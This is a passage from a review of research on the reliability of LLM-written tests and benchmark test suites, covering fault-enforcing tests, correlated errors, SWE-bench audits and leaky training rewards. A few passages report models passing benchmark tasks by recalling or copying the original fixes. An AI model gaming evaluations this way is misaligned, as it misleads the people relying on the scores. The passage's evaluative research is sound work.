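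Warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might be buggy did not change the pattern. Descriptive names did help, since replacing test and variable names in developer-written tests with ones like "test0" and "var0" lowered accuracy by up to 15 points. A name such as "shouldThrowForExistingPath" gives the model a clue about what the code should do, even if the code does something else.

*Rethinking the Influence of Source Code on Test Case Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) similarly reported that models wrote more accurate tests when given correct code than when given incorrect code.

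The effect persists in more recent models. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) covers five models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model wrote ten solutions to every task in three collections of Python problems. From the incorrect solutions that passed at least half of the reference tests, the researchers chose the hardest fault for each task. Tests that the models wrote before any code detected about 25% of these faults. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14%, and asking the models to reason step by step made no difference.

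The models in this experiment could repair tests that didn't compile but not tests that failed, so keeping only passing tests cannot explain the drop. Tests written first also missed three quarters of the faults. Some probably lacked the right input, and others may have contained the same misreading as the code, since the same model wrote both.

*Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), a survey, covers 20 methods in which a model writes assertions. Of these, 75% include the program under test in the prompt, but only 30% include a specification and 20% include documentation.

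### Approved faults in a growing project

A test that treats a fault as correct behavior can stay in a project for a long time. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted small faults in 145 past changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but a model could detect when given both the correct and the faulty code.

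Claude Haiku 4.5 then acted as a developer's assistant. It received the code before the change and the faulty code after it, and had up to six turns to write a test that ran the changed lines and passed. Charoosaei and colleagues ran each test on both the faulty version and the correct one.

| On the faulty code | On the correct code | Effect of the test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
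| fails | passes | reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| passes | fails | enforces the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| passes | passes | misses the fault | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| fails | fails | rejects both versions | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

An ordinary tool would discard every test that failed on the faulty code, including all those that revealed a fault. Of the tests it would keep, 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas enforced the fault.

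In one example, a SciPy function checks whether the caller has left out an optimizer. The planted fault reverses the check, so a call with the default settings raises an error. The generated test expects that error, so it would fail if someone corrected the check. Between 37% and 57% of the tests that enforced a fault expected an error.

Charoosaei and colleagues followed 2,480 of the tests that enforced a fault through later changes to the projects. By the end, 83% to 91% still enforced it. Nearly all the others stopped doing so because developers had rewritten the faulty code, and only seven began to detect the fault. The projects' own tests exposed the fault at some point in 36% of the SciPy cases, but in only 6% of the Qiskit cases and 8% of the pandas cases. If a developer later fixes such a fault, the generated test fails, and the developer has to work out whether the test or the fix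 is wrong.

These percentages may not hold for real bugs, which are often more complex than planted ones. The experiment used only one fairly small model. A stronger model might notice more faults, but Charoosaei and colleagues suggest it might also be better at following the instruction to make the test pass.

### Three wrong answers against two right ones

Taking a vote among several solutions avoids relying on one program, and it works well if the solutions make different mistakes. But suppose a model writes five versions of the largest-sum function, and three start the running best at 0. On [2, -1, 3], all five return 4. On [-5, -2], they return 0, 0, 0, -2 and -2, so the vote makes 0 the expected output. The test then passes the three faulty programs and fails the two correct ones.

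How often the majority is wrong depends on whether the solutions make mistakes independently. If each solution independently has a 20% chance of being wrong on an input, at least three of five are wrong only 5.8% of the time. With 11 solutions, a majority is wrong about 1.2% of the time. But if the mistake comes from a misreading that all the solutions share, the vote is wrong 20% of the time, however many solutions there are.

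Writing programs separately does not make their mistakes independent. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, and the researchers ran each program on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the failures were independent.

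Two programs can fail on the same inputs even if their programmers never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. For example, if a fifth of all inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random half of the hard ones and on none of the rest, then each program fails on 10% of inputs. Both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 5% of the total, whereas independent failures would coincide on only 1%.

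Programs by the same model probably have even more in common, since they come from the same training and often the same prompt. This may be why Ma and colleagues found that errors clustered more tightly in model-written programs than in human ones. Using several models should help, although the combined test suites of Egashira and colleagues showed that different models can share blind spots. Those gaps in tests don't show how often different models make the same coding mistake.

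### Checking the answers behind an audit

Xie and colleagues faced shared mistakes when looking for wrong programs that contest judges had accepted and when comparing test generators on new Codeforces problems. They took expected outputs from human solutions, then checked those outputs in several ways.

For Codeforces problems, the expected outputs came from up to three accepted human solutions, which all had to agree. As a check, Xie and colleagues compared these outputs with the most common answer among model-written solutions that had passed the sample tests, using 1,795 inputs for 41 problems. The most common answer differed from the human one on 15 inputs, and the human answer was right each time. Brute-force programs confirmed this for 13 inputs, all from one problem. The other two, from a second problem, were too large for brute force, so the verdict relied on the agreement of three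 human solutions that had passed Codeforces' full tests.

A vote of these model solutions would therefore have been wrong on only 0.8% of the inputs, but those inputs affected two of the 41 problems. The number of affected problems matters more when scoring programs, because one wrong expected output makes a suite reject every correct solution.

Human solutions can share mistakes too. In their audit of AtCoder, Xie and colleagues used eight accepted solutions to each problem as references, all with clearly different code. One agent's tests produced 729 repeatable failures among the accepted submissions. The researchers then ran the inputs that caused these failures on a sample of 80 accepted submissions to the same problem. For 125 of the failures, most of the sample gave the same output as the failing program rather than the eight references, so the researchers stopped counting those failures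 as errors.

These 125 withdrawals were 17% of the 729 failures, but 123 of them came from one problem. A vote of all 200 sampled submissions to that problem confirmed the correction. A few shared mistakes in the references can therefore produce many false reports of failure.

Having a model write a new solution was not fully reliable either. On one AtCoder problem, the new solution was based on the same misreading of the problem statement as the wrong submissions it was supposed to check. A brute-force calculation by two different methods showed that it was wrong.

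Relying on a single reference would also have hidden some bugs. Xie and colleagues confirmed 589 wrong submissions in this part of the audit. With one reference per problem, they would have found only 92.5% of them, missing about 44, but with three they would have found them all. If a reference makes the same mistake as the program under test, both give the same wrong output and the test passes.

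### Finding mistakes without an expected output

Comparing programs can reveal errors even without a trusted solution. If one program returns 0 on [-5, -2] and another returns -2, at least one must be wrong, though the comparison doesn't show which. This holds for any legal input with only one right answer.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turned this observation into a measure. For a given task, let *E* be the probability that a random program from a model gives the wrong output on a random input. The incoherence, *I*, is the probability that two such programs give different outputs on the same input. They proved that

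*I* ≤ 2*E*.

Two programs can disagree only if at least one is wrong, and the probability of that is at most the sum of their separate probabilities of being wrong, which is 2*E*. An incoherence of 30%, for example, therefore means that the error is at least 15%.

The inequality gives no upper limit on the error. The table shows what happens on [-5, -2] if a model has written ten programs, all the faulty ones return 0, and the tester draws two of the ten at random, possibly the same one twice.

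| Faulty programs out of ten | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 32% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 80% | 32% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% |

Ten programs with the same fault can agree with each other just as ten correct ones do. Agreement therefore doesn't prove that the programs are correct, although it can be evidence of correctness if the model that wrote them rarely repeats its mistakes.

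Valentin and colleagues measured how often a model does so. They had 16 models write ten programs for each of 426 short Python problems from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval, and compared the programs on 1,000 generated inputs per problem. They used a reference solution to identify wrong outputs, though the measure itself does not need one.

Where comparison with the reference found an error, the model's programs disagreed with each other on 69% of MBPP tasks and 66% of HumanEval tasks. On the remaining third or so, the programs were wrong on some inputs without any observed disagreement. The average error on tasks without disagreement was still 19% on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks. Agreement was therefore evidence of correctness, but much weaker evidence on MBPP than on HumanEval.

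Using more programs per task revealed more mistakes. With GPT-4o, two programs detected 40% of the faulty cases on MBPP, ten detected 72% and fifty detected 81%. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more varied, from 0.2 to 1 increased detection from 54% to about 80%. Increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 raised detection by only 6 points; extra inputs cannot reveal a mistake that all the programs share.

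The measure was more dependable for comparing models. Ranking the 16 models by how often their programs disagreed gave almost the same order as ranking them against the reference solutions, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. A model that consistently makes the same mistakes would rank too high, but this apparently did not happen often enough to change the order much.

Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the undetected errors may come from the task descriptions or the reference solutions. If a description doesn't say whether a run may be empty, ten programs may all return 0 on [-5, -2] while the reference returns -2. Comparing the programs can't show which answer is right, because that depends on what the person who wrote the description meant.

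## Audits of benchmarks and official test suites

Most of the detection rates above depend on verdicts from a contest judge or a benchmark's own tests, which researchers took as correct. Several groups have checked such verdicts by adding tests or reading programs by hand, and found wrong programs that had passed and correct ones that had failed.

### Early estimates from AlphaCode

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes DeepMind's system for solving contest problems. The system's developers collected problems from Codeforces, which truncates tests longer than about 400 characters. To measure how often wrong programs passed the tests they could collect, they randomly chose 50 problems that a small version of the model had apparently solved and read one passing program for each. They did the same for two other benchmarks, APPS and HumanEval.

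| Tests | Average tests per problem | Passing programs that were wrong | Passing programs that were wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not measured |
| CodeContests, collected tests only | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, with generated tests | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

The developers generated the extra tests by randomly changing existing inputs, for example by increasing a number or swapping two characters. They kept a changed input only if 30 correct solutions gave the same output for it. They also dropped problems that had fewer than five tests or the same answer on every test, so the new tests may not account for the whole fall from 62% to 4%.

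The 4% comes from two programs out of 50, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 13%. The shares also depend on how often the model wrote correct programs. The model made a million attempts at each CodeContests problem, so even a suite that caught nearly all wrong programs would have let some through.

The evaluation of *CodeContests+* showed that the new tests also rejected many correct programs. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of how much models gain from repeated attempts, examined 122 CodeContests problems. For 35 of them, the tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset listed as correct. One cause was illegal inputs, on which 30 correct solutions can still agree. If the largest-sum problem allowed at most 100 numbers, 30 correct programs might give the same answer for a list of 200, while another correct program with room for only 100 crashed.

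### EvalPlus and the HumanEval scores

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) extended the HumanEval tests with a system called EvalPlus. The researchers showed ChatGPT the standard solution to each problem and some existing inputs, and asked it for more difficult inputs, which gave them a starting pool of about 30 per problem. A program then picked inputs from the pool at random and changed them according to type, for example by adding 1 to a whole number or removing an item from a list. It added each valid new input to the pool, so it could change that input again.

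Two such changes could expose the faulty largest-sum function. Removing the first and last numbers from [2, -1, 3] leaves [-1], for which the function wrongly returns 0.

For 83 of the 164 problems, the researchers wrote conditions that every input had to satisfy, such as *n* > 0. The final suites had an average of 764 tests per problem, about 80 times as many as before.

One HumanEval problem asks for the numbers that two lists have in common, in ascending order. ChatGPT's program sorted them but then put them into a Python set, which doesn't preserve order. The original tests missed the mistake because Python happened to return the numbers in those tests in ascending order. When both lists are [6, 8, 1], the program fails because it returns [8, 1, 6] in the standard version of Python.

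The table shows the percentage of problems that each model solved with a single program.

| Model | Original tests | Extended tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2 | 64.6 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3 | 67.1 |
| StarCoder | 34.1 | 29.3 |

About one in seven of the GPT-4 programs that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. More tests lowered every model's score on OJBench too. Liu and colleagues also emphasise that two open models, WizardCoder and Phind, overtook ChatGPT on the extended tests. The evidence for this change in ranking is weaker than for the fall in scores. WizardCoder led ChatGPT by only two problems. When the researchers averaged over many programs per problem instead of using one, the ranking was the same with both sets of tests, with Phind first, ChatGPT second and WizardCoder third.

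Liu and colleagues then looked for smaller suites that would work nearly as well as the full one. They tried keeping just enough tests to preserve the full suite's branch coverage, its mutation score, or its ability to catch wrong programs written by other models.

| Tests used | Average tests per problem | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 9.6 | 88.4 |
| Chosen to preserve branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0 |
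| Chosen to preserve mutation score | 11.4 | 82.9 |
| Chosen to catch other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 78.7 |
| All extended tests | 764.1 | 76.2 |

The suite that preserved coverage exposed only about a fifth of the additional wrong programs that the full suite exposed. The suite based on other models' mistakes exposed about four fifths, which suggests that different models often fail on the same inputs.

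Liu and colleagues also found 18 defects in the standard solutions when they rewrote all 164. Ten were logic errors, five were unhandled edge cases and three made the program too slow. One function that checks dates was meant to reject day 31 only in months with 30 days, but a missing pair of brackets makes it reject day 31 in every month, including December. None of the original tests included a valid date on the 31st. If the researchers had kept this solution as the oracle, their new tests would have failed programs that accepted such dates correctly. The 21 failures that Tanaka and colleagues later counted came from running the original solutions on these extended tests.

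### Wrong programs that AtCoder accepted

Contest judges usually have much larger test suites than HumanEval, but they also accept wrong programs. In *Who Judges the Judge* (2023), Kaibo Liu and colleagues ran random tests on 541,552 programs that AtCoder had accepted for 939 problems. They found wrong programs for 43.1% of the problems, according to *Codehacks* (2025), a dataset of inputs that contestants used to break each other's programs. Xie and colleagues point out that Liu's study used a majority vote to decide which outputs were right and did not separately certify each finding.

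In August 2026, Xie and colleagues published an audit with stricter checks. They chose 106 medium-difficulty AtCoder problems with only one correct output per input. For each problem, they took the first 200 accepted C++ programs that compiled, or all if there were fewer, for 20,375 programs in total. A coding agent received each problem statement and one accepted solution, and wrote up to 50 test inputs per problem. It did not see the official tests or the programs under audit.

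Eight accepted solutions supplied the expected outputs. The researchers started with the programs that failed the agent's tests but neither crashed nor gave wrong answers on the official ones, then removed doubtful cases in several steps. The table shows the results for an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| Check | Programs removed | Programs left |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 746 |
| Do the official tests expose the program as too slow? | 10 | 736 |
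| Does the failure happen again on a second run? | 7 | 729 |
| Does a larger group of accepted programs support the expected output? | 125 | 604 |
| Is the difference more than a rounding error? | 15 | 589 |

A validator also had to accept each failing input. A model wrote the validators from the problem statements alone, without seeing the inputs they would check. Each validator had to accept every official input for its problem and reject an empty file. A model from a different family then tried to get invalid inputs past a sample of the validators. It produced 354 malformed inputs and 62 that had the right format but broke a rule, such as a "tree" containing a loop. The validators rejected all 416.

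As a last check, a model wrote new solutions without access to the earlier expected outputs. The researchers ran these solutions on the inputs on which 545 programs had given wrong answers and found no mistakes in the expected outputs. The other 44 programs had crashed, and the researchers traced the cause of each crash.

One of those 545 programs looks for repeated pieces in a string. It stores the lengths of matching pieces in a table, but it doesn't update the longest length found so far when it fills in the first row. For the two-letter string "aa", the right answer is 1 and the program prints 0. The official tests evidently had no case that depended on the first row.

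The 589 programs covered 74 of the 106 problems. Grouping those with nearly identical source code left 578 groups, so the programs were not mostly copies of a few mistakes.

Four other agents each found between 514 and 597 wrong programs, and all five together found 906, or 4.4% of the sample. One of the researchers checked 203 of the 906 by hand and confirmed that every one was wrong. The researchers calculated from 202 of these cases, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1.9% of the findings are false.

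Xie and colleagues dropped another 1,094 programs from this larger total because every input on which they failed was illegal. Without validators, the audit would have flagged more programs wrongly than correctly. None of the 589 programs found by the GPT-5.4 agent was dropped for this reason, so the agents differed greatly in how carefully they followed the constraints.

### Why the AtCoder count is a lower bound

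The 906 programs leave out every faulty program that all five agents missed and every program whose only fault is being too slow. Some of the 1,094 dropped programs may also be wrong, since the researchers didn't look for legal inputs that would break them.

The overlap between agents gives a rough estimate of how many wrong programs they all missed. The other four agents found 776 wrong programs altogether, including 459 of the 589 (78%) that the GPT-5.4 agent found. If they also found 78% of all the wrong programs in the sample, the total would be 776 / 0.78, or about 1,000, and all five agents would have missed about 90.

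This estimate assumes that a program one agent catches is no easier than average for the others to catch. But some faults are easier for every agent to find, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low.

The share of wrong programs on AtCoder as a whole could be higher or lower than 4.4%. The sample contains only 8.9% of the accepted C++ programs for these problems, and early submissions may differ from later ones.

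### Programs that the official tests rejected

The agents' tests could find faults that AtCoder had missed and still be worse overall. Xie and colleagues therefore also ran them on 26,682 programs that AtCoder had rejected, excluding any that no suite in the comparison made crash or give a wrong answer. The official suites detected 93.6% of these programs, the five agents' suites between 91.9% and 93.2%, and random inputs 82.7%.

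The official suites fall short of 100% mainly because the scoring did not count timeouts. Over 90% of the programs they "missed" ran out of time on an official input. The agents' rates may be slightly too high because the researchers did not remove illegal inputs before this comparison. When they checked later, up to 3.8% of an agent's inputs were illegal.

The official suites caught 1,136 programs that the GPT-5.4 agent's tests missed. Together with the 589, this shows that each suite finds faults the other misses. The two counts come from different groups of programs, so comparing them doesn't show which suite is better. A contest judge could catch more faulty programs by adding an agent's tests to the official ones, but would miss some by replacing the official tests.

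### Wrong patches that passed SWE-bench

SWE-bench is a benchmark built from problems that users reported in Python projects on GitHub. A model receives the report, called an issue, along with the project's code, and writes a patch, a set of changes meant to fix the problem. Hidden tests then check the patch. Some come from the developers' own fix and failed before that fix was applied, while others check that the rest of the project still works. In 2024, OpenAI had software developers review the tasks and released 500 of the better ones as SWE-bench Verified.

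In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write more tests for these tasks. GPT-4o first finds where a test belongs in the project, narrowing the search from files to functions to lines. If the developers' patch and a model-written patch behave differently on a new test, two of the researchers decide whether the original tests were too weak.

In one task, a function that fits a curve to data must handle missing values. One model's patch passed the original test, which had values missing from both *x* and *y*, but failed a new test with values missing only from *x*.

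Yu and colleagues found weak tests in 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On those tasks, 92 of the 584 patches that had passed were wrong. They also found that the scoring program could mistake a line of description in the test log for a test name. Correcting this fault exposed another 79 wrong patches in the benchmark. The two leading systems had scored 55.0% and 54.2%, but both ended up at 53.6%.

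Faults in the scoring program can undermine any test suite, however good its tests are. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an older experiment in which systems repaired the interpreter that runs PHP programs. The scoring used the repaired interpreter to help judge its own tests.

In *SWE-ABS*, an overlapping group (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to write much more demanding tests. For each fix, the model first wrote tests for related lines of code that earlier tests had missed. It then wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and new tests to catch them. Three models voted on whether each of these patches was really wrong. The researchers ran the finished suites on 11,041 patches that came from 30 leading systems and had passed the original tests.

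| Added tests | Tasks with at least one newly rejected patch | Patches rejected | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 of 500 | 105 | 0.7 points |
| SWE-ABS | 251 of 500 | 2,184 | 14.6 points |

The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. SWE-ABS rejected about 20 times as many of the same patches as UTBoost did, so an audit with weak tests can greatly underestimate the number of wrong patches. Earlier audits, which *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises, had reported lower rates than the 19.8% from SWE-ABS. One found that 12.75% of 251 patches were wrong but had passed, and another found an average of 7.8% for three systems on SWE-bench Verified.

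Unlike the AtCoder count, the 19.8% figure is not a secure lower bound. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests by hand and found that those for 53 tasks required particular details of the developers' patch. They corrected these tests before calculating the final results. Excluding the 53 tasks would reduce the number of rejected patches from 2,184 (19.8%) to 1,683 (15.2%).

Even a test that passed this inspection can be disputed. In one task, the database client in Django, a web framework, must be changed to pass the password through an environment variable. The developers' patch first converts the password to text. A new test uses a number as the password and rejects 25 patches that lack this conversion. But the request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so whether those patches are wrong depends on what a user could reasonably expect.

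### Tests that reject correct patches

Researchers who start with patches that passed can find only tests that are too weak. OpenAI started with failures and mostly found tests that were too strict. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit, which covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task.

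Auditors found serious problems in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the code that the task description did not mention. One test for the code checker Pylint imports a function, `get_annotation`, that the developers had added in their fix. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails immediately. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked behaviour that the description did not ask for. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two other faults that the developers had fixed at the same time.

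Tests based on one fix can be unfair, partly because correct fixes can differ. Wu and colleagues report that in a study of 177 correct patches, 45 differed from the developers' versions, and some changed a different part of the program.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because models found them difficult. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The total could be higher, since the engineers did not examine the other 362 tasks in this audit.

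Passing an unfair test can also be a sign that a model has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI tested models from three companies and found that each model could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks.

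### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken.

Models did much of the reviewing. An automated filter examined each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 tasks. Agents based on OpenAI's Codex then investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them judge whether a competent programmer could work out a missing requirement. A researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision, judging 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, to be broken.

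Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming an opinion from the description, tests and developers' patch before looking at the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken. The reviews differed most on weak tests, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in only 4.1%. The agents were apparently better at noticing overly strict tests than weak ones.

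The other problems were overly strict tests, descriptions that left out requirements, and descriptions that suggested the wrong behaviour. An overly strict test and an incomplete description can be the same mismatch. For example, adding the name `get_annotation` to the Pylint task's description would make its test fair.

The review covered only the 286 flagged tasks, so the count leaves out any broken tasks among the rest. OpenAI gives no results for a sample of unflagged tasks, which would have helped estimate how many broken tasks the filter missed. The engineers' final labels were also not fully independent of the models, because the models had selected the tasks and the engineers could eventually see the automated analysis.

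The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks by the time of the audit. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, since sound tasks make up only 70% of the benchmark. Some of those passes could come from incomplete patches that weak tests accepted, and others from lucky guesses or knowledge of the original fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already stopped using SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

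Yu and colleagues also tested patches for 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and their stricter tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points. The drop was slightly larger than on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are older and easier, so harder tasks do not necessarily have stronger tests.

### Reference tests by agents in ProgramBench

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of these problems by testing what a program does rather than how its code is organised. (A different Yang group built TestCase-Eval.) The model is given a working program and its documentation, but not its source code, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the SQLite database and the FFmpeg video software.

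An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the hidden tests. It could read the source code, documentation and existing tests, and it ran the original program to find the expected outputs. It repeatedly measured line coverage and wrote tests for uncovered lines.

The original program is a better oracle here than in ordinary testing. A faithful copy should reproduce its bugs, so it is correct to record faulty behaviour as the expected output. The model under test can also run the original program and so discover details missing from the documentation.

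Yang and colleagues used a program to flag weak tests, such as those that checked only whether the program being tested reported success, or that accepted any of several outputs. The agent then had to revise them. The researchers discarded any test that the original program did not pass every time or that a dummy program could pass. This left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per task.

They also audited all 200 tasks for unfair tests and found no test that used an option missing from the documentation. In five tasks, the output could have depended on details such as decimal precision, but no test checked them.

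The evidence that the tests are thorough is less direct. The suites run an average of 79.7% of the original programs' lines, according to *SpecFirst* (2026), a study of agents that used the same benchmark. For some projects, Yang and colleagues compared the suites' coverage with that of the developers' own tests. The agent's tests covered more of the data-processing tool Miller (86% against 72%) and slightly less of PHP (62% against 65%). The researchers did not report how many programs known to be wrong the tests would catch, so the benchmark's detection rate is unknown.

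None of the nine models in the original experiment passed every test for any task, so false accepts could not have raised the main score. Unfair tests, which reject correct programs, would have been a greater danger, because one is enough to fail a correct program. If one test in a thousand were unfair, and such tests were spread at random, a suite of 770 tests would have a 54% chance of containing at least one.

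## Experiments that train or select models with generated tests

Developers use test results to train models and to choose one program from many attempts. If the tests are good enough for this, the resulting programs should also do better on tests that weren't used in the training or selection.

### What a reward teaches

In reinforcement learning for code, a model usually writes a group of programs for the same problem. In the simplest scheme, a program that passes every test gets a reward of 1, and any other program gets 0. A common method called GRPO scores each program by subtracting the group's average reward from the program's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes the model more likely to write programs with positive scores and less likely to write those with negative scores.

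Suppose a model writes eight versions of the largest-sum function. Two are correct, three start the running best at 0, and three add up the whole list. The suite contains correct tests of [2, -1, 3] and [3, -4], and may also test [-5, -2]. The table shows each program's score.

| Test of [-5, -2] | Correct programs | Programs that start at 0 | Programs that add up the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
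| none | +0.77 | +0.77 | -1.29 |
| expects -2 | +1.73 | -0.58 | -0.58 |
| expects 0 (wrong) | -0.77 | +1.29 | -0.77 |

If the third test is missing, training therefore encourages the programs that start at 0 as much as the correct ones, and if its expected output is wrong, training encourages only the programs that start at 0. When no program can pass one of the tests, all eight rewards are 0, so the scores are also 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

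### Training on weaker and stronger tests

Three groups that built tests for contest problems have compared them with older tests by training the same model on each set. They measured how often the trained models solved LiveCodeBench problems in a single attempt.

*HardTests* (He and colleagues) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems, using either its own tests or those from TACO. *Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with the same model. Its dataset keeps a generated input only if two accepted solutions give the same output for it. *CodeContests+* trained the larger Qwen2.5-32B with either its own tests or the original CodeContests tests.

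| Study | LiveCodeBench problems | Before training | Older tests | New tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 105 problems | 38.5% | 37.0% | 39.4% |
| Fu and colleagues | all difficulties | 54.1% | 57.3% | 59.1% |
| *CodeContests+* | easy | not given | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| *CodeContests+* | medium | not given | 78.6% | 81.2% |
| *CodeContests+* | hard | not given | 32.9% | 34.0% |

The new tests did better in every row, but the gains are small and each comparison has weaknesses. The 2.5-point lead reported by He and colleagues amounts to fewer than three of the 105 problems. The lead was larger when the models had ten attempts at each problem, as the model trained on HardTests solved 64.8% and the one trained on TACO solved 57.1%. Fu and colleagues gave each model its own set of tests and 3,000 problems that Qwen3-4B could sometimes solve according to those tests, so the problems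 may have differed as well as the tests. *CodeContests+* used the same problems for both models, but apparently chose ones on which the new tests were at least 90% accurate for both correct and wrong programs, which favours the new tests.

These experiments don't show whether false accepts or false rejects did more harm. For example, on programs written by models, TACO's tests accepted more wrong programs and rejected more correct ones than HardTests did.

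He and colleagues also tried a simpler kind of training, in which a model learns to imitate a selection of its own solutions. They trained three copies of Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 solutions each: one on solutions that passed HardTests, one on solutions that failed, and one on a random mixture. All three got worse at solving problems in one attempt, falling from 38.5% to 36.0%, 34.0% and 32.8% respectively. With ten attempts, the copy trained on passing solutions improved from 56.2% to 60.0%, while the one trained on failures fell to 54.9%. Selecting solutions that passed the tests therefore gave better results than using a random mixture.

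### A comparison that found almost no benefit

Stronger tests made little difference in a more tightly controlled experiment, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), which fixed its main analysis in advance. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 short Python problems from MBPP, with either the three or so original tests per problem or about 105 extra tests from EvalPlus, and repeated each kind of training five times.

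The model trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training, because those tests were easier to pass. On new problems, it scored only 0.20 points below the model trained on the extra tests. The 90% confidence interval for this gap runs from -0.42 to 0.74 points, so the experiment rules out a large average effect at this scale. Both models improved by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP problems.

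Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward under the original tests but failed the extra tests, and found that 47.6% were definitely wrong. Many of the others had failed because of defects in the extra tests, such as illegal inputs or wrong expected outputs.

Training did not seem to make the mistakes more common. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests stayed roughly level through 400 training steps, and it did not grow in a longer run of 800 steps either. In most of the cases that Zhang checked, the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs, so the original tests had apparently missed existing mistakes.

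Zhang could also predict which problems would lead to wrongly rewarded programs. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs per problem, and Zhang measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share had a correlation of 0.80 with the share of programs wrongly rewarded during training. A developer with a stronger suite for comparison could use the same check to decide which suites to improve first.

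The average may hide some harm. On 47 new problems whose original tests were weak, the model trained on original tests scored 1.6 points lower than the other model. But a few problems accounted for most of this difference, and two other small models did not clearly show the same pattern.

Zhang's result doesn't necessarily contradict the three earlier comparisons. MBPP problems are much easier than contest problems, and the models were small. The older contest tests also rejected many correct programs, which may have hurt training more than the wrong programs they accepted.

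Adding tests written by a model can make false rejects more common. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes Rajan's audit of benchmarks based on real software. When a model wrote tests to close gaps in the existing tests, 61.9% of the new ones were defective and rejected the developers' own fix.

### Random errors

Several researchers have deliberately added errors to test results so that they can control how often the errors occur. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP and swapped pass and fail in every test result for randomly chosen groups of programs.

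Without errors, the model averaged 89.0 out of 100 on new problems. Its average stayed within one point of that with 20% of groups reversed and fell by about two points with 30% reversed. The true losses could be larger, since the 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

A simple calculation shows why training can survive so many errors. Reversing all the results in a group turns each program's score from *A* into -*A*. If this happens with probability *p*, the average score is

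(1 - *p*)*A* - *pA* = (1 - 2*p*)*A*.

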